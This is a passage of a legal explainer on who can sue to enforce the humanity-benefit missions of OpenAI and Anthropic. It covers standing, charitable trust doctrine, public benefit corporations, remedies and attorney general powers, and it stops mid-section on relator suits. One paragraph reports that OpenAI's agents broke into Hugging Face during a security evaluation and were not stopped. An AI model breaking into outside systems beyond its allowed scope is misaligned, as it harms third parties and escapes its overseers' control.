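# Who can sue to enforce an AI company's charitable or public-benefit mission

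## What it takes to enforce a company's mission in court

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, have written a duty to benefit humanity into their founding documents. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a charity, and a charity still controls it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written by a group of critics, quotes that charity's purpose, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines AGI as AI systems that do most economically valuable work better than people can. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a for-profit company with a similar commitment in its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates a corporation. A sentence of this kind in a certificate is called a mission clause.

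If OpenAI built AGI and the benefits went to a few thousand shareholders, everyone else would have reason to complain, but hardly any of them could sue. Typically, only the directors of a nonprofit like OpenAI's and the state's attorney general may sue to enforce the board's duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. The attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and represents the public as the beneficiary of charities. A lawsuit must therefore normally come from either a member of the board being challenged or an elected official. Most of the debate about enforcing AI companies' missions concerns possible exceptions to this rule and what happens to it once a charity puts its business into a for-profit company.

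### Five requirements

A suit to enforce a mission needs a binding duty, a plaintiff with standing, a court with jurisdiction, a claim brought in time, and a remedy the court can order. The suit fails if any one of these is missing.

Most of the ideals that companies publish create no legal duty. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) recounts that Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus for investors, but the words had no legal force. In contrast, OpenAI's directors would be breaking the law if they ignored the terms of its 2015 certificate, which OpenAI attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it sent to California's charity registry. Under those terms, the corporation's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to the stated purposes, and no part of its income or assets may benefit a private person. How much the terms demand is less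 clear, since the 2015 purpose clause was that the technology "will benefit the public", with no measure of benefit and no deadline.

Standing is the legal right of a particular person to bring a particular claim before a court. A customer who pays OpenAI for a service and never receives it can sue over the contract, but generally cannot sue the board for neglecting OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity. In most disputes standing goes unnoticed, because the person who was harmed is also the person to whom the defendant owed a duty. Standing is harder to establish for charities, because a nonprofit's directors owe their duties to its purposes, which cannot sue.

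Jurisdiction is a court's power over the kind of dispute and over the defendant. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, so courts in both states have power over it. Delaware law governs its directors' duties, and disputes about them usually go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in California, wherever they incorporated. Parties can also settle some questions of jurisdiction by agreement. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), or MOU, which sends disputes about the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Anthropic's lawyers similarly gave the trust that elects part of the company's board an extra trustee in Delaware, with a narrow administrative role, so that the trust could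 use Delaware's courts and law (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

In the best-known case so far, Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money early on, sued to undo its turn toward profit. A federal judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that Musk had filed too late, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. Filing deadlines are probably harder on mission suits than on most others, because a company can leave its mission by small steps over many years. A court may tell someone who sues at an early step that nothing has gone wrong yet, but if they wait until the departure is plain, it may tell them that the filing period began long ago.

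A plaintiff must also ask for something a court can order. A judge cannot order AGI to benefit humanity, but can block a transaction, return assets to a charity or remove a director. Musk asked the court to remove Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and to undo the conversion to a for-profit business. Money is a poor remedy in these cases because whatever directors repay for squandering a charity's assets goes to the charity, and the plaintiff may have spent years paying lawyers for no personal gain.

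### State-law standing and injury under Article III

State and federal courts in the United States apply different tests for standing. A plaintiff who brings a state-law claim in federal court has to meet both.

State law determines who may enforce the duties it creates, and the answer depends largely on whether the plaintiff is the attorney general, a director, or a stockholder. Personal loss often matters little. An attorney general who sues a charity's board has lost nothing personally, and neither has a director who sues fellow directors on the charity's behalf.

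Federal courts also apply their own test, because Article III of the US Constitution confines them to "cases" and "controversies". In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show a concrete, personal injury that is actual or imminent, a causal link between the defendant's conduct and that injury, and a likelihood that winning the case would repair it. A grievance that the plaintiff shares equally with the whole public fails the test. A promise to all of humanity fits this test poorly, because the most natural complaint about a breach is one that everyone shares equally.

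A plaintiff can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a start-up might have built its product expecting OpenAI to publish its code, then lost money when OpenAI stopped. That loss is concrete and might well satisfy a federal court. But a business loss does not by itself give the start-up a right under nonprofit law to enforce the charity's purpose, so it would still need some other claim, such as breach of contract.

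If California passed a law allowing any resident to sue a charity that strays from its mission, residents could sue in the state's own courts, because Article III does not bind state courts, as the Supreme Court repeated in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989). In federal court, they would still need to show a personal injury. In a similar case, *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that the sponsors of a California ballot measure had no standing to defend it on appeal in the federal courts, even though California's supreme court had concluded that they could defend it under state law.

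State courts also limit who can sue. Delaware's judges turn away people with no real stake in a dispute, though they do this out of self-restraint, not because Article III requires it. State court is still the right place to sue for a plaintiff who has a right under state law but no personal loss. A defendant can sometimes move such a case to federal court, but if the federal judge finds no Article III injury, the case goes back to state court.

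### Three legal forms

Who can sue under state law depends first on what kind of legal entity holds the mission. OpenAI and Anthropic use three kinds between them.

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. OpenAI's 2015 certificate ruled out stock, and its early bylaws made the directors the corporation's only members. Only they could elect or remove directors, so no investor could vote them out. The board runs the corporation for its charitable purposes. If OpenAI's nonprofit ever closes, the 2015 certificate directs whatever remains after its debts are paid to another tax-exempt organization or to a government for public use.

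Stockholders own a public benefit corporation (PBC) and by default elect its board, as in any other company. But in Delaware, a PBC's directors have a "balancing duty" to weigh the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit identified in its certificate of incorporation. A PBC can also issue a special class of stock that gives its holders the power to choose directors, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

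A purpose trust is the least familiar of the three. In an ordinary trust, someone gives property to trustees to manage for particular people, called beneficiaries. In a purpose trust, the trustees manage the property to achieve a stated aim, and there are no beneficiaries. The older common law allowed such trusts only if they were charitable, but most states, including Delaware, now allow noncharitable ones too. Beneficiaries ordinarily take a bad trustee to court, so a purpose trust needs someone else to enforce it, appointed by the founder or, if the founder doesn't choose anyone, by a court.

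### How OpenAI and Anthropic reached their present structures

Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the founders had believed a public charity would serve their mission most effectively. Some time after the founding, the wording about all of humanity replaced a vaguer clause about benefiting the public.

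Frazier (2025) recounts in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* that by 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the most advanced AI. They set up a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. Investors' returns were capped at up to a hundred times their investment, and anything beyond the cap was to go to the nonprofit. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

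In late 2024 Altman explored ending the nonprofit's oversight. Researchers, legal scholars and former employees objected, and OpenAI began talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. On May 5, 2025, it announced a revised plan under which the nonprofit would keep control and the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation.

OpenAI signed its MOU with California's attorney general in October 2025, and its board chair announced on October 28 that the recapitalization was complete (Taylor 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC, which has the same mission and no cap on investors' profits. The Foundation's stake was then worth about $130 billion. By September 2026 it was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026).

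The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of stock, not from the size of that stake. Under the MOU, this stock gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors for as long as the Foundation holds it. It is doubtful how independent this control is in practice, because as of September 2026 all but one member of the Foundation's board also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI remains a private company but expects to be ready for a stock market listing in 2027 (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

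Anthropic's founders organized it as a Delaware PBC, and it has never had a charity at the top. Its first investment documents, in 2021, provided for a committee that would later elect directors. In 2023 the company turned that idea into the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a purpose trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an experiment. The trust holds Class T, a special class of stock that at first let it elect one in five directors and now lets it elect a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that by October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of seven seats, though one of the four was vacant.

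Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the listing also gives a company belonging to the co-founders a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. People who buy stock on the exchange therefore get a say over only a minority of the board, and the founders can outvote all of them together. However, buyers who hold enough shares have a right to sue over the balancing duty, which members of the public lack.

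Both companies now do their business through a PBC. They differ in what stands above it.

| Company | Entity | Legal form | Who chooses the people in charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit corporation | Its own board |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC | PBC | The Foundation's board |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, PBC | PBC | The LTBT for a majority of directors; stockholders, led by the founders, for the rest |
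| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Purpose trust | Its own trustees |

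## Which mission statements bind and which are aspirations

OpenAI has put its promise to benefit humanity in its certificate of incorporation, an agreement with California's attorney general, a charter on its website, tax forms, blog posts and emails. The legal force of the promise depends on where it appears.

### Mission documents ranked by legal force

| Where the mission appears | What creates the duty | To whom the company owes it |
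| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. A nonprofit's certificate of incorporation | Corporate law and the law of charitable trusts | The charity and, through it, the public |
| 2. A restricted gift agreement | The charity's acceptance of a gift on stated conditions | The purpose of the gift and, in some cases, the donor |
| 3. A contract with a regulator | The agreement itself | The attorney general, acting for the public |
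| 4. A PBC's certificate of incorporation | Delaware's statute on PBCs | The corporation and its stockholders |
| 5. OpenAI's 2018 Charter | Nothing, unless a binding document adopts it | Nobody |
| 6. Founders' emails and blog posts | Nothing, though they can be evidence of a purpose | Nobody |
| 7. Slogans | Nothing | Nobody |

A nonprofit's certificate of incorporation ranks first because it governs everything the charity owns. A restricted gift agreement can be more exact, but it covers only the gift. If a donor gave OpenAI's nonprofit $10 million on the written condition that it be used for safety research, the nonprofit could not spend that money on advertising ChatGPT, but the condition would not restrict the nonprofit's other funds.

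A contract with a regulator binds a company like any other contract. OpenAI cannot end its memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General unless both sides agree in writing, so a future board must keep the terms even if it dislikes them.

The mission clause in a PBC's certificate is binding too, but it is less demanding, since directors need only balance the mission against other interests. A PBC can also amend the clause. Anthropic's 2021 certificate, quoted in Willison (2026), defined its public benefit as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions say "the long term benefit of humanity" instead.

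OpenAI's *Charter* sets out the principles the company uses to carry out its mission, including a commitment to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The Charter used to have some legal force because the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit arm put the Charter's principles ahead of profit, as Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out in a May letter. That agreement lapsed when the arm became a PBC. The MOU requires the PBC to publish the Charter, but Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that the Charter would have to be in the PBC's certificate to bind the company, and it is not. A board that ignored the commitment would break a public promise and might breach the MOU, but it would not violate the certificate.

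Emails and blog posts matter mainly as evidence, and much of Musk's case for a founding promise relied on them. According to an April open letter from Not For Private Gain (2025), Delaware courts look beyond a certificate of incorporation only if its text is ambiguous. California courts are more willing to look beyond the text, and will consider outside evidence for any meaning the words could reasonably have. Google's "Don't Be Evil" motto would not be evidence of a charitable purpose, because Google never had one.

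### How a purpose clause binds a charity's assets

A charitable trust is a legal duty to use certain assets only for a stated charitable purpose. Creating one doesn't require a signed trust deed. In California, a nonprofit's purpose clause is enough, as the state Court of Appeal's decision in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977) illustrates.

Queen of Angels was a nonprofit corporation that had run a Los Angeles hospital since 1927. In 1971 it leased the hospital to a private operator for 25 years, at a minimum rent of $800,000 a year at first and $1 million later. It planned to spend much of the rent on free clinics for the poor. The attorney general objected that the corporation held its assets in trust for a hospital. The court agreed, and its reasoning went as follows:

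1. The articles of incorporation (California's name for the certificate) declared charitable purposes. That declaration placed a charitable trust on all the corporation's assets, even gifts from donors who had attached no conditions. The Supreme Court of California had laid down this rule in 1953, in a dispute over whether a home for the elderly was exempt from tax.
2. The main purpose was to run a hospital. The corporation had "Hospital" in its name, and the articles listed several purposes that all revolved around a hospital. They did not mention clinics.
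3. The corporation's conduct fitted this reading. It had run a hospital without a break for 44 years, raised money from the public for it, and told the tax authorities that this was its business.
4. The plan would end that purpose. The judges were willing to assume that the clinics were just as worthy, but that was not the issue. Queen of Angels could keep running a hospital and keep its assets, or it could give up the hospital and lose the assets to the successors that its articles named.

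The judges relied on *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, a 1964 decision of the Supreme Court of California. The trustees of an osteopathic college wanted to turn it into an ordinary medical school, and the attorney general declined to act because the change would not harm the public interest. The court called that test "clearly incorrect". A charity has to use its assets for the purposes for which it received them, even if another use would also do good. The case had not yet gone to trial, so the court decided only that the complaint, if true, described a breach.

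OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and it has not conceded that California's rule applies to it. Delaware law may lead to a similar result. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), which Not For Private Gain quotes, Delaware's Supreme Court held that those who control a charitable corporation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". OpenAI's 2015 certificate also contains the "irrevocably dedicated" wording that California's courts look for.

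### Changing the purpose

A charity can usually amend its purpose clause, but the assets it already holds must generally still be used for the old purpose. Otherwise, a board could escape the trust with a vote. In *Holt*, the trustees had amended the articles to remove "osteopathic" from the college's name, and the court still let the suit proceed.

OpenAI has also amended its purpose clause. Under its 2015 certificate, the purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, which the company would seek to open-source "when applicable". By April 2020 the purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. An argument that money raised before the change is still bound by the older purpose would probably fail, because "when applicable" lets the board decide when to publish OpenAI's code.

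A court can also change a charity's purpose, under a doctrine called cy pres. If the original purpose becomes illegal, impossible or impracticable, a judge may redirect the assets to a similar purpose. The charity's own wishes do not bind the court. In *Metropolitan Baptist Church of Richmond, Inc. v. Younger* (1975), a California congregation dissolved its church and proposed five recipients for the assets. The trial judge held that the assets had to be used for the purpose in the church's articles, which was to run a Baptist church of a particular kind in Richmond, although no other church of that kind existed in the county.

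OpenAI would struggle to show that its purpose has failed, even if a rival built AGI first, because its Charter commits it to consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve it.

### Is "benefits all of humanity" too vague to enforce?

Queen of Angels lost because everyone agreed that a clinic is not a hospital. It is much harder to name something OpenAI might do with AI that plainly fails to benefit humanity. Critics of mission clauses conclude that the words are too vague for any court to apply.

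The vagueness does not make the clause invalid. Charity law has long allowed purposes as broad as relieving poverty or advancing education, and a charity's beneficiaries are supposed to be an indefinite group.

The clause also has some clear limits. It is about AGI, so a foundation that gave up its say over AGI to fund medical research would be doing good work outside its purpose. Not For Private Gain compares this to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes. OpenAI's certificate also rules out private gain, which is easier for a court to assess than benefit to humanity because the court can trace where money went.

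Within those limits, directors have a great deal of freedom to decide how to pursue the charity's purpose, although in practice a court decides what that purpose is. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess informed decisions by directors without a conflict of interest, and they generally extend this deference to nonprofit boards. The rule does not let a board abandon the charity's purpose. Under *Oberly*, even a transaction approved by disinterested directors does not bind the charity if it clearly threatens the charity's purpose or assets.

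A court could judge fairly well whether OpenAI's nonprofit had sold assets too cheaply, because it can compare the price with expert valuations. In a similar dispute in Queen of Angels, the order of nuns that ran the hospital claimed $16 million for past work, and the board settled by promising a pension to every nun over 70, at an initial cost of $309,600 a year. The California Court of Appeal upheld a finding that the deal was invalid, because the claim had no reasonable basis and the pensions went even to nuns who had never worked at the hospital. If OpenAI's nonprofit sold assets to the PBC, a court would probably give its directors little deference, because nearly all of them sit on both boards and would owe duties to both sides.

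The valuation could still be difficult. In the 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the investors' cap. It received a 26% stake and a warrant for more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain could not determine whether this was a good trade, because OpenAI had not fully disclosed the terms of the caps or the warrant. A court could order OpenAI to produce them.

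Releasing a risky model is a harder case. A judge is unlikely to overrule the board by weighing the benefits to hundreds of millions of users against a small chance of disaster, but could examine how the board reached its decision. On safety and security matters, the MOU bars the PBC's directors from considering anything except the mission. If the minutes showed that they had released a model to meet a revenue target despite a warning from their safety staff, that would be strong evidence of a breach.

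Outsiders rarely see such evidence. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The public does not know which models the committee wanted delayed or why. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". It is unclear whether the committee knew. OpenAI also has not disclosed what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, so a plaintiff might first have to prove that the mission-only rule covered internal testing.

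A decision to slow research for safety would be the hardest to challenge. OpenAI took steps to slow its training in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. The mission does not require OpenAI to build AGI quickly, or at all, so it would be hard to argue that OpenAI breached it by delaying AGI's benefits. Courts would also defer to OpenAI if someone complained that it should have slowed down and did not. The Charter's commitment to stop competing with a rival and assist it seems more definite, but a court would still have to decide whether the rival is "value-aligned" and how near to AGI counts as "close".

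### Two readings of OpenAI's duties

In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (May 15, 2025) treats its charitable duty as largely financial. OpenAI says the nonprofit's assets are mainly its equity in the for-profit business, which it has always held for charitable purposes. It says the nonprofit acquired part of that equity in 2019 in exchange for other assets, at fair value based on an independent valuation. OpenAI therefore sees no diversion of assets, even if a charitable trust covers everything the nonprofit owns. It also says employees and investors may profit because OpenAI could not pursue AGI without paying for talent and computing power. It compares itself to the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that controls the company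 behind the Firefox browser.

Not For Private Gain argues that control over how OpenAI develops AGI is the most important asset and that no price could replace it. Its April letter cites a 2002 case in which Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling interest in Hershey Foods. The court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate. On this view, building AGI is only a means to the mission, so an advantage over competitors cannot justify giving up the safeguards that put the mission first.

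By the time OpenAI replied to the petition, it had agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. Not For Private Gain answered in its May letter that the power to choose the PBC's directors was not enough. Those directors must balance the mission against profit no matter who elects them. If the nonprofit removed one for favoring profit, the replacement would have the same duty and might have to make the same choice. The letter therefore asked for a clause in the PBC's certificate putting the mission first in all decisions. OpenAI later accepted such a rule, but only for safety and security.

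The California cases support Not For Private Gain on the principle that a good price does not excuse a charity from its purpose. Queen of Angels was going to receive substantial rent and spend it on charity, and it still lost. But the facts of those cases differ considerably from OpenAI's. Queen of Angels meant to stop running a hospital, while OpenAI is still developing AI, and its nonprofit still appoints the board of the company that does the work. A court would have to find that OpenAI had abandoned its purpose while carrying on much the same activity, and the courts in *Queen of Angels* and *Holt* made no such finding.

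### The removal of "safely"

US charities describe their mission each year on Form 990, a public tax return. OpenAI's forms for 2022 and 2023 gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Ebrahim, in *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, noticed that "safely" was missing from the form for 2024, which came out in November 2025 and gave the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that every earlier filing had included "safely", but the texts in the article show the word only in 2022 and 2023. Earlier forms had referred to "safe AI technology".

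Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, argues that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if neither mission mentions it. OpenAI says it changed the words to serve the same goal. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, called the deletion "not that consequential" in an interview for Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026). He reasons that the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety and security, and that the Foundation keeps a veto over those matters.

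Fried is probably right about the legal effect. A tax form does not define a charity's purpose, and the purpose that Not For Private Gain quotes from the April 2020 certificate already lacked the word "safely". The 2024 form brought OpenAI's description of itself into line with that four-year-old clause. Delaware's attorney general also still interprets the clause as including safety. In an announcement carried in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, the office refers to the nonprofit's "public safety mission".

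The old forms could still help a plaintiff. In *Queen of Angels*, the court counted the hospital's statements to tax authorities as evidence of its purpose, and OpenAI told the IRS for two years that its AI would benefit humanity "safely". The edit that removed "safely" also removed "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Losing that phrase may matter more, since it would have helped anyone who accused the board of putting profit first.

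### What a court can order

An injunction is usually the most valuable remedy, because it can stop a transaction before the assets are gone. The plaintiffs in *Holt* sought one against the college's conversion. They also asked the court to declare what the college's purposes were, which could be useful with a clause as broad as OpenAI's. The Supreme Court of California allowed both claims but required the plaintiffs to add the California Osteopathic Association to the suit, because the injunction would block its contract with the college. By the same logic, anyone suing to stop an OpenAI deal might have to add the investors in that deal to the suit.

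A court can also remove directors. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain asked for the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision on restructuring. Judges are reluctant to remove directors and usually want proof of dishonesty or serious abuse of office, not just a bad decision. Removal also does little if the remaining directors choose a like-minded successor.

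If the assets have already been transferred, a court can order their return. *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), another case before the Supreme Court of California, concerned a nonprofit that had dissolved and allegedly given its land to its own members for nothing. The petitioners against OpenAI wanted the attorney general to move its charitable assets to charities "fully independent of OpenAI". OpenAI replied that *Lynch* did not apply because its nonprofit had received fair value for what it transferred. Reversing the 2025 restructuring would also be much harder than returning land, which is easy to identify, because employees and outside investors now hold shares in the PBC, and many of them paid for those shares in good faith.

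## The attorney general's power over charitable assets

Each of these remedies requires a plaintiff, and for a charity that is usually the state's attorney general. If a trust supports two named children, either child can sue a trustee who takes the money. A fund to treat a city's sick has no named beneficiaries who could sue, because nobody knows who will fall ill, so charity law gives the right to sue to a public officer. In OpenAI's case, that officer represents "all of humanity" as the beneficiaries, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

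### Why a public officer enforces charities

In England, the attorney general, as the Crown's lawyer, sued trustees who misused charitable gifts. The suit was brought in the name of the monarch, who was *parens patriae*, or parent of the country, and had a duty to protect people who could not protect themselves. The Charitable Uses Act of 1601 listed charitable purposes in its preamble, such as relieving the poor and repairing bridges, and set up commissions to investigate abuses. Courts in Jersey, a Crown dependency, still ask whether a purpose falls within the spirit of that list, and the attorney general there remains the guardian of charity, according to *The Attorney General's Role in Relation to Charities*.

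American states gave the Crown's role to their own attorneys general, though courts hesitated at first. In 1819 the US Supreme Court refused to enforce a charitable bequest from Virginia because it thought the courts' power over such gifts came from the 1601 statute, which Virginia had repealed. It changed its position in *Vidal v. Girard's Executors* (1844), after historical records showed that English courts had enforced charities before 1601. Brody's survey of charity regulation in the *Indiana Law Journal* still discusses the American attorney general under the heading of parens patriae.

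The rule also has a practical purpose. The legal scholar George Bogert argued that a charity's beneficiaries are a "large and shifting class", and that if any of them could sue, trustees would face constant lawsuits from people who could not prove they would ever receive anything. With OpenAI, one person might sue to stop a model's release while another sued to speed it up, and a settlement with one would not bind the other.

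This worry is much weaker for some plaintiffs, such as directors. A charity may have only a dozen of them, so letting them sue does not open the courts to the general public. That helps explain why the exceptions mostly cover small groups with a definite link to the charity.

### Delaware and the Howard Hughes case

Delaware's attorney general has this power under common law, the rules judges have built up through their decisions, and does not need a statute to sue a charity. Delaware's clearest statement of this rule came from a dispute over a medical research institute that the businessman Howard Hughes founded in 1953. Hughes was its sole trustee and died in 1976 without naming a successor. An executive committee, in which two men held the majority, took charge. In July 1978 it amended the institute's certificate of incorporation to abolish the office of trustee and give itself the trustee's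 powers.

The attorney general sued over who should run the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, and William Lummis, who administered Hughes's estate in Delaware, joined the suit. The institute accepted that the attorney general could sue but asked the court to dismiss Lummis. The court did so in *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (Marvel, 1979). Hughes had no financial interest in the institute, and his powers over it ended with his death, so his estate inherited no interest that would let it sue.

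Lummis also relied on an old doctrine that a charity's founder, and later the founder's heirs, may inspect the charity and correct its management. Marvel held that the doctrine no longer applied. Heirs can be numerous and hard to find, and some may resent the institution that received the family fortune. Marvel concluded that the attorney general has "exclusive power to bring actions to enforce charitable trusts".

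The suit continued without Lummis. In 1984, the court restated the rule in *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, a decision in the same litigation, and appointed new trustees.

Delaware's courts still rely on *Wier*. *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc* (Wright, 2026) applied it to a small foundation whose founder and only director had died. The founder's widow asked the court to backdate her election as director to cover about $80,000 in donations the foundation had made while it had no board. The attorney general accepted her as director but objected to the date. Wright, a magistrate in the Court of Chancery, recommended denying the request, partly because the founder's position had not passed to the estate.

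Even in Delaware, the attorney general's power is not exclusive. *Wier* concerned a founder's estate, and directors can still sue on a charity's behalf. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 35, Part IV, Title 12* also lets a trustee, the trust's creator or "any interested person" ask a court to redirect a charitable trust whose purpose has failed, with notice to the attorney general.

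Others can start some cases, but they must normally include the attorney general. In *Trustees of New Castle Common v. Gordy* (1952), a charitable corporation wanted to sell land, and the only parties were the corporation and the buyers, who all wanted the sale to go through. The Delaware Supreme Court cited the general rule that the attorney general should be a party to suits about a charitable trust.

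### California's list of plaintiffs

California Government Code section 12598 gives the attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts and protecting the assets of "public benefit corporations". In California that term means charitable nonprofits rather than for-profit PBCs like Anthropic. The attorney general can recover the reasonable costs of a successful case, including fees for lawyers, auditors and experts. The court divides these costs between the charity and the individuals it finds responsible, so an enforcement action can reduce the assets it is meant to protect.

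"Primary" implies that others may sue too, and the California Legislature's *Corporations Code section 5142* says who they are.

A charity may sue over a breach of its charitable trust. This helps when a new board wants to recover what an old one gave away. Because a board is unlikely to authorize a suit against itself, a member of the charity may also sue in its name. Some environmental groups have thousands of voting members, but OpenAI's early bylaws made the directors its only members. Under those bylaws, member suits would not let anyone besides the directors sue.

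An officer may sue without being a director. If the OpenAI Foundation were a California corporation, its treasurer could sue over a payment that the board had approved. Officers usually depend on the board for their jobs, so few are likely to try. Ordinary employees, including safety researchers, are not on the list of people who may sue.

Under *Turner v. Victoria* (Guerrero, 2023), a director may sue fellow directors, recover damages for self-dealing, and ask a court to remove a director guilty of malfeasance.

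The statute also covers anyone with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets held in trust. A reversionary interest is a right to get property back. Suppose a donor gave a charity a building on the condition that it would return to the donor's family if safety research there stopped. The family could sue. A donor who attached no conditions would find it harder to qualify. A ChatGPT subscriber would not qualify, because a subscription gives no interest in the charity's assets.

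The last parties on the list are the attorney general and any relator, a private person whom the attorney general permits to sue in the state's name. The attorney general must receive notice of suits by anyone else on the list and may intervene in them.

The attorney general's "monopoly" is therefore only a default. The general public cannot sue to enforce a charity's mission, but California has made exceptions for people with particular positions or interests.

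Section 5142 also protects those who made contracts with the charity. A court may cancel or block a contract only if all its parties are in the lawsuit, the result would be fair, and no party gave value in good faith without actual notice of the trust. OpenAI's early investors might struggle to show that they lacked notice, because OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had clearly notified them that its mission took precedence over profit. They could reply that they knew about the mission but not that a particular asset, such as software the nonprofit had transferred, was subject to a trust.

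### Powers short of a lawsuit

Charities must notify California's attorney general before they dispose of most of their assets. The *California Code, Probate Code* requires trustees to give at least 20 days' notice before disposing of all or substantially all of a trust's charitable assets, and Corporations Code section 5913 has a parallel rule for nonprofit corporations. The California Code of Regulations' *Notices and Requests to the Attorney General* sets the threshold at 75% of the charity's assets, by book or market value. A charity cannot avoid the requirement by splitting a deal. For example, if a charity with $100 million in assets sold $40 million of them to a buyer in March and another $40 million to the same buyer in May as part of one plan, it would have to give notice and disclose any opposition it knew of or expected.

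The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), from a group of nonprofits and labor leaders, argues that section 5913 required OpenAI to report the 2019 transfer of staff and technology to its for-profit arm. OpenAI says it did report the change, and cites an annual filing dated November 30, 2020. That was 20 months after it announced the for-profit arm, too late for the attorney general to stop the transfer.

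A notice requirement also gives the attorney general less power than a consent requirement. *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 999.5* requires a nonprofit health facility to get the attorney general's written consent before it transfers a material amount of its assets. California has no such rule for AI charities, so an attorney general who objects to a deal has to sue or threaten to sue.

The power to investigate is probably more useful. Government Code section 12588, which the petition quotes, lets the attorney general investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes. The office can order people to give information under oath and hand over documents before filing suit. It could ask for the minutes of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example. A private critic would normally have to file a lawsuit and survive a motion to dismiss before seeing them.

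Charities must also account for their assets in regular sworn reports, described in the California Department of Justice's *Text of Proposed Regulations*. The attorney general may suspend or revoke the registration of a charity that breaks the supervision rules.

The attorney general can even prevent other people from winning a case. Under the California Code of Regulations, no court may grant a remedy for a self-dealing transaction, meaning one in which a director has a material financial interest, if the attorney general has approved it. If a charity bought computers from a director's company with the attorney general's approval, another director could no longer win a self-dealing claim over the purchase. Even without approval, filing a full written notice of the transaction starts a two-year deadline for such claims. A charity can also ask for a ruling on whether the attorney general would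 oppose a change to its articles.

An attorney general can also give up a lawsuit in return for promises. A California statute reproduced by FindLaw lets the state's attorney general accept an "assurance of voluntary compliance" from someone who agrees to stop a practice. The Delaware Department of Justice said in October 2025 that it did not object to OpenAI's restructuring, but it set conditions, including advance notice of significant governance changes. Such agreements can go further than a court judgment because a company may promise things that charity law does not require.

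### Suing as a relator

Someone with no place on section 5142's list can ask to sue as a relator. California's procedure comes from quo warranto, an old type of lawsuit that challenges a person's right to hold public office. The rules apply to "any law" that requires the attorney general's permission to sue in the state's name. They work as follows:

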